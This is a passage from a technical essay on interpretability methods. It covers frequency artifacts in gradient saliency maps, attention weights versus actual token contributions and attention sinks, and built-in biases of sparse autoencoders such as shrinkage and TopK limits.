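In the function sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), the fast wave contributes at most 0.01 to the output and is practically invisible in a plot. But in the derivative, cos(x) + cos(100x), both waves are equally strong.

SmoothGrad counteracts this. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies a wave of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 0.02, the fast wave in the derivative shrinks to 14% of its strength while the slow one hardly changes. Together, differentiation and averaging multiply each frequency by

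ω exp(−σ²ω²/2),

which is largest at ω = 1/σ. The method thus emphasizes a band of frequencies, and the user selects the band by choosing the noise level.

The choice of noise level can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose the output depends on pixel A through a wave of frequency 10 and on pixel B through an equally strong wave of frequency 100. Without noise, B's gradient is ten times as large as A's. With σ = 0.05, A's gradient is 8.8 and B's is less than 0.001. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that such reversals can occur in a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, and suggest combining results from many noise levels.

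In this theory, frequency describes how fast the output oscillates as a single pixel gets brighter, not fine detail across the image. The theory therefore cannot by itself explain a grid that repeats every two pixels. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) connect the two kinds of frequency in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that when neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, sharp changes in the network's function also appear as fine detail in its gradient map.

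To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how smooth the activation function was. On a subset of ImageNet, the average spatial frequency of the gradient was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with a smooth version of it (in the paper's units). ReLU either passes a gradient in full or blocks it, which plausibly adds fine detail. The result shows that activation functions can have a large effect on gradients even when the downsampling stays the same.

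### Noise or real sensitivity

A gradient is an exact derivative, so specks in a saliency map are not measurement errors. In the uniform-image example, brightening a pixel with a gradient of −1 lowers the sum of the outputs. The grid is misleading only if it is read as information about the image.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether saliency maps highlight irrelevant pixels. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random values, which carried no information about the class. The trained network was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps were nonzero on the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful. However, a nonzero gradient means that the network's score does respond to those pixels. A better reading is that the maps accurately reflected a network that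 had not learned to ignore pixels irrelevant to the task. This supports the paper's own explanation that networks let irrelevant features through.

Herdt and colleagues came closer to separating artifacts from real sensitivity. In trained ResNets, they replaced every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions and bilinear downsampling between them, then trained these replacements to imitate the originals. The saliency maps became smoother, and ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, so the network evidently does not need the grid to classify images.

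Herdt and colleagues then computed saliency maps at hidden layers with DeepLift, which compares an image's activations with those of a reference image. The modified networks scored 2.14% higher than the originals on insertion, where higher is better, but also 11.8% higher on deletion, where lower is better. Smoothing only the backward pass of the original networks improved insertion by 0.84% and worsened deletion by 16.2%. They suggest that the original networks may really depend on some pixels more than on their neighbors. If so, smoothing the gradient hides a real property of the network, even though that property results from the stride rather than the object.

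Muzellec and colleagues hold that the high frequencies are uninformative. They used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x),

and found that a filtered gradient predicted this almost as well as the original. The strength of this evidence depends on the changes ε that one tries. A smooth change has almost no overlap with the high-frequency part of the gradient, so it could not reveal an error there.

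Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues take the opposite view, that smoothing reduces faithfulness. They measure this loss by how much a method changes the average frequency of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad changes it by 0.017 for ResNet50 but only 0.001 for a vision transformer, which is consistent with the small benefit of filtering for the vision transformer. But this measure counts any removal of high frequencies as a loss, so it cannot show whether the removed part was worth keeping.

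### Whether the score favors smooth maps

The gains from filtering also depend on the faithfulness score. Muzellec and colleagues checked the score for bias by applying it to two kinds of random maps. One had a single smooth blob at a random position, and the other had the same pixel values scattered over the whole image.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 |
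| Random blob | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 |
| Scattered pixels | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 |

They found no apparent bias toward smooth maps, and scattered maps scored slightly better. This rules out a reward for smoothness in the wrong place, but not a reward for smoothing a map that is already roughly right, because a random blob usually misses the object.

Smooth maps seem likely to score higher on insertion simply because they are smooth. A smooth map reveals whole regions, such as an eye or an ear, while a speckled one reveals isolated pixels that look like nothing in the training set. In a test that used random noise as the starting image, filtering the plain gradient on ResNet50 raised insertion from 0.27 to 0.37 but raised deletion, where lower is better, from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion improved for only one of the seven gradient methods in that test. If filtering mainly removed false information,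 both scores should have improved.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* provides more direct evidence. Adding and removing blocks of pixels instead of single pixels changed SmoothGrad's insertion score on ResNet50, although the saliency maps were the same.

| Block size | SmoothGrad | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0.212 | 0.494 |
| 3×3 | 0.350 | 0.494 |
| 5×5 | 0.384 | 0.495 |
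| 7×7 | 0.408 | 0.496 |

RISE hardly changed because its maps are already smooth. Much of SmoothGrad's disadvantage therefore came from the single-pixel test, and part of filtering's benefit may come from adapting the map to that test.

### Filtered gradients in 2026

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared gradient methods with Ra-NEM, a separate network that learns to rank pixels. Filtering raised faithfulness from 0.294 to 0.308 for plain gradients and from 0.374 to 0.407 for Integrated Gradients, both far below Ra-NEM's 0.607.

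The true gap is hard to determine. The comparison is supposed to be for ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores match the averages over four networks given elsewhere in the paper. On ResNet50 alone, plain gradients score 0.396 without a filter. Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 is for ResNet50, and its average over the four networks is 0.494. Ra-NEM also has an advantage because it is trained to directly optimize the insertion and deletion curves that the faithfulness score measures.

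The results for individual networks, all without filtering, say more about the role of max pooling.

| Network | Max pooling | Integrated Gradients | RISE | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | yes | 0.313 | 0.532 | 0.395 |
| ResNet50 | yes | 0.397 | 0.568 | 0.607 |
| ConvNeXt | no | 0.332 | 0.253 | 0.468 |
| Vision transformer | no | 0.456 | 0.336 | 0.506 |

Integrated Gradients scores lower than RISE on both networks with max pooling and higher on both without it. This fits the idea that max pooling contaminates gradients, but the networks differ in many other ways, and much of the reversal comes from RISE scoring lower on the networks without max pooling. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth maps suit VGG16 and ResNet50 but may suit networks that process images in patches poorly. A low-pass filter also smooths maps, so it could have the same drawback on those networks.

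Ra-NEM produced its maps about twice as fast as the plain gradient method, so speed is no longer a clear reason to prefer gradients either. But Ra-NEM first requires about 12 to 16 minutes of training for each network it explains, while a filter requires only a suitable cutoff.

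## Interpreting a network by what its modules compute

Grids in saliency maps and sinks in attention maps both look like information about the input, but their form comes from an operation. This suggests a general reason to work out what a module computes before interpreting anything measured inside a network.

The argument has three premises. First, any measurement of a network, such as a gradient or an attention weight, mixes what the network has learned with the effect of the operation. Second, anyone who knows the operation can often work out its effect in advance. Third, ignoring that effect changes the conclusions one draws about the network.

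For gradients, the mixing is easy to confirm, because those of an untrained ResNet50 have nearly the same high frequencies as those of a trained one. Attention sinks form only during training, so a comparison with an untrained network would miss them, but the requirement that attention weights sum to one still affects every attention map. The effect is only partly predictable. For example, the strides of a music decoder determine where its spectral peaks can be, but not how high they are.

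The claim about conclusions needs the most evidence, since a distortion can be real but too small to change a conclusion. Supporting the claim requires cases in which researchers drew a conclusion and then had to revise it after taking the operation into account.

### Attention weight and contribution

An attention head applies an output matrix W_O to its weighted average of the value vectors v. Because both steps are linear, W_O can come first:

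o_i = Σⱼ a_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) = W_O v_j.

Token j therefore contributes the product a_ij f(x_j), while an attention map shows only a_ij. The table gives an example with two tokens whose transformed values are single numbers.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Transformed value | −0.25 | 5 |
| Contribution | −0.2 | 1 |
| Share of the output (0.8) | −25% | 125% |

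Token A has four times the weight of token B but only a fifth of its effect, and it pushes the output in the opposite direction.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the contribution, ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖. The paper applied this measure to BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, on 992 Wikipedia passages. In one head, the length of f(x) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so equal attention weights could produce contributions of very different lengths.

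Earlier researchers had found that BERT attends heavily to its separator token, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. This is because the weight and the length of f(x) largely canceled for separators, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Like separators, commas and periods received a lot of attention but contributed little.

Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's position in a list from most to least frequent and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. Someone looking only at attention maps would conclude that BERT treats common and rare words much alike.

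The team's other experiment was on German-to-English translation. Researchers had tried to match German words to English words by finding the largest attention weight, and concluded that the resulting alignments were noisy. The next table compares error rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Alignment based on | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 68.5% | 29.8% |
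| Length of the contribution | 60.4% | 25.0% |

The best layer now did better than fast_align, a standard alignment program (28.4%), though not as well as another, GIZA++ (21.0%). However, much of the improvement came from matching each German word with the English word that the decoder has just read. The usual method, which matches it with the word that the decoder is about to write, gave an error of 47.7% with weights and 41.4% with lengths. Which word to match also depends partly on what the module computes, because in early layers the query comes mostly from the word just read.

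Gradient-based methods do not always account for the length of the value vectors, although *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) holds that they do so implicitly. It depends on which variable one differentiates with respect to. The derivative of af with respect to a is f, which leaves out the weight, while the derivative with respect to f is a, which leaves out the length, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out.

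### Direction and the rest of the layer

Even the exact contribution to a head covers only part of what a layer computes. A transformer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector and then normalizes the sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the calculation to both steps without approximation. According to *GlobEnc* (2022), this showed that the existing vector has a huge influence, so the model preserves each token's vector more than it mixes in others. An attention map can thus make a layer appear to move far more information between tokens than it does.

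Length also leaves out direction, which matters in the example above because token A works against token B. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each contribution points along the output o:

c_ij = a_ij · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, f(x_j)).

These values sum to 1, but a single value can be negative or greater than 1, like the −25% and 125% in the table. For several heads, o is their combined output.

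The next table shows the fraction of the variation in c that the factors explain in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Weight and length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length and direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For the first token, which is usually the sink, the attention weight barely predicts the contribution. For later tokens, direction adds more than length does. But c is defined as the product of attention weight, length and direction, so these figures describe the measure and are not evidence that it is the right one.

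Removing tokens gives better evidence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, predictions worsened most when the tokens with the largest contributions were removed, and least when those with the smallest were removed. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. The main tests excluded sinks, so their results apply only to ordinary tokens.

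Sinks turned out to be more than a place to put unneeded weight. Their value vectors are short but tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while other tokens' values have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Suppose the sink's value is −0.25 and the other values average 1. With weight a on the sink, the output is

−0.25a + (1 − a) = 1 − 1.25a.

The head's output is zero when the sink has 80% of the attention weight, and −0.25 when it has all of it. A head's output can therefore be closest to zero when some attention remains on other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, shrinking the sink's value vector toward zero steadily worsened predictions. This should not happen if the vector has no effect, though a retrained model might not need it.

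The distinction also affects how people count sinks. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token with a large attention weight but a small contribution. But the practical criterion they describe uses only attention, for instance by requiring a weight a thousand times the average. Such a criterion cannot distinguish a sink from a token that many others attend to for good reason.

### Sparse autoencoders and shrinkage

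Interpretability tools also consist of modules, so they too have inductive biases. The sparse autoencoder is a prominent example. A single entry in a network's internal vectors often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and using only a few at a time.

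A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns an internal vector x into a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the learned direction of feature i. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where the second term keeps most strengths at zero. People then interpret each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it most.

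The penalty makes the strengths too small. With a single feature whose true strength is x, and a factor of ½ for convenience, the autoencoder minimizes

½(x − f)² + λ|f|.

For positive f, the derivative is f − x + λ. The minimum is therefore at f = x − λ if x is greater than λ, and at f = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.8, a strength of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. The first feature was about three times as strong as the second but now appears eight times as strong. This effect is called shrinkage, and we can predict it from the formula without training an autoencoder.

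*Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* measured this shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a small language model with six layers. In five of them, the rebuilt vectors were on average 84% to 89% as long as the originals. These figures probably overstate the shrinkage, because any imperfect reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original even without a bias, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They instead calculated how much the rebuilt vectors would have to be rescaled to fit the originals best, and confirmed that autoencoders with the usual penalty shrink their output.

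The simple derivation is incomplete because it implies that the loss of strength does not depend on how often a feature is active. Retraining the decoder without the penalty in the Pythia experiment showed that frequently active features needed larger corrections. The correction factor had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of frequency. The retraining removed 24% of the extra perplexity caused by the autoencoder, so most of the damage had other causes or could not be repaired this way.

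Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced gated autoencoders, which apply the penalty only when deciding whether a feature is active and estimate its strength separately. This eliminated shrinkage and required about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction. Correcting the strengths alone in an ordinary autoencoder gave only a small part of the improvement, so the penalty evidently also distorts the learned directions, which rescaling the features cannot correct.

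Another remedy, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) compared TopK with a penalized autoencoder on a toy network. The network has only 8 dimensions for 32 synthetic concepts, so it represents just the 22 most important. Refitting the strengths of the same active features raised them by 22.5% in the penalized autoencoder and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, but hardly changed them in TopK. Strengths account for much more of the error here than in the language models, probably because the toy network's directions are easier to learn.

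### Which concepts each autoencoder can find

TopK removes one bias but introduces another, and no design avoids bias entirely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together, so something else has to favor one decomposition over another.

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the region in which a feature can be active to derive what several designs assume. JumpReLU is like ReLU but sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. SpaDE, their own design, compares x with a set of learned points and activates the features whose points are close.

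| Autoencoder | Where a feature is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those that such a boundary can separate |
| TopK | within certain ranges of direction | those with different directions and equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a learned point | those that are far apart |

If three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a ReLU feature can isolate the one at 1 or the one at 3 but not the one at 2, because it is active only on one side of a cutoff. Direction cannot separate the concepts either, since all three lie in the same direction from zero. A feature that responds to points near 2 can isolate the middle concept.

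The experiments followed this pattern. On clusters of points in a plane, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) if a straight line could separate it from the others. Otherwise, their F1 score never exceeded 0.5. SpaDE reached 1 in both cases.

A separate test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of features for all five, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

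These clusters are artificial, but some real concepts seem to have similar shapes. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues also trained autoencoders on DINOv2's tokens for ten classes of photographs. SpaDE's features matched single classes best, with perfect scores for a few classes, such as French horns and gas pumps.

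This does not make SpaDE the right tool in general, because the tests used concepts that exclude one another and SpaDE sometimes split one concept into several. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) separates methods that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. Which assumption suits a given network is an empirical question, and an autoencoder built on either one will return features whether or not it holds.

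### Independence over time

Most sparse autoencoders also process each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this assumes. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, and minimizing a sum of penalties is equivalent to assuming a prior probability of the form

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ |fₜ|) = Πₜ exp(−λ|fₜ|),

where fₜ now stands for all the feature strengths at token t, and |fₜ| for their sum. A product of separate factors means independence, so the objective treats the features at one word as unrelated to those at the next. It also assumes that every position needs about the same number of features.

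Language does not behave this way. In the models studied, the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variation in a token's vector, and the vectors' effective number of dimensions grew as the text went on.

Lubana and colleagues therefore split each vector into a part that attention predicts from earlier tokens and a new part that a sparse autoencoder describes. They trained this method and three ordinary autoencoders on a billion tokens from the language model Gemma 2 2B. On web text, the new method's reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as the best ordinary autoencoder's. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar each set of features was to the slowly and quickly changing parts of the model's vectors.

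| Features | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predicted part of the new method | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part of the new method | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers first take it for a noun. Clustering the words by their ordinary features matched this mistaken reading, while clustering them by the predicted part grouped them correctly. Someone who used only the ordinary autoencoder might wrongly conclude that Gemma had misread the sentence.

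Part of this advantage may come from how the new method works. The predicted part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and such an average tends to change slowly whatever the model represents. Its smooth change through stories and conversations is therefore weak evidence about what Gemma represents. Editing the model is a stronger test. After Gemma was given a random walk on a small network of words, replacing the predicted part steered Gemma's next word as intended for four of nine target words. No other set of features allowed such edits.

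Treating tokens as independent is also only a soft bias. An ordinary autoencoder can still learn features that stay active for many tokens, because each token's vector already contains information about its context. TopK's limit of k active features, by contrast, is a hard constraint that more training data cannot relax.

### Modules in unintended roles

One objection to this approach is that analyzing a module may reveal little about a trained network, because networks often use modules in ways their designers did not foresee. Zero padding keeps feature maps the same size, but it also gives a network information about where the edges are. Attention is meant to gather information, but with a sink it can act as a gate that blocks information.

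The objection holds against describing a module by its purpose. Anyone who defined attention as a way of finding relevant tokens would misread every attention sink. The objection is weaker against describing a module by the operation it performs, because even an unintended use has to work through the same formula.

The objection does weaken the claim that one can work out the effect in advance, because a formula limits what a module can do but may leave many options open. For example, the attention formula allows a sink's value either to be zero or to oppose the other tokens, and only measurements on trained models showed that the second is common.

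### From operations to algorithms

A further objection is that knowing every operation in a network does not reveal the algorithm it has learned. All the attention heads in a language model compute the same formula, but because their weights differ, one may detect apostrophes while another copies names. Even an exact list of contributions to a head's output does not show what the contributed vectors represent or whether later layers use them.

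Bal's toy network shows what an analysis of the operation can and cannot establish. Researchers commonly count a concept as recovered if some feature of the autoencoder has nearly the same direction, ignoring the sign. Of 22 concepts that passed this test, 2 had a matching feature that was never active when the concept was present. In a badly trained autoencoder, the number was 17. Some of these features matched the concept's direction almost perfectly.

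Part of the failure follows from ReLU. Networks can store two concepts that rarely occur together in opposite directions, d and −d. Ignoring sign, a feature with direction d matches both, but ReLU sets its strength to zero whenever the concept at −d is present. The feature therefore can't detect that concept, although adding or subtracting d can still change how strongly the network represents it. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether opposite directions need separate features. Using one feature for both would be one way to avoid the problem.

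In the badly trained autoencoder, other features were inactive because their values were not among the k largest, which are the only ones TopK keeps. The formula shows that this can happen, but which features TopK drops depends on all the learned weights, so Bal had to run the autoencoder to find out. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2, the same test found only 7 of 83 concepts, and the matching feature was inactive for one of them. Seven concepts are too few to tell how common the problem is in real language models.
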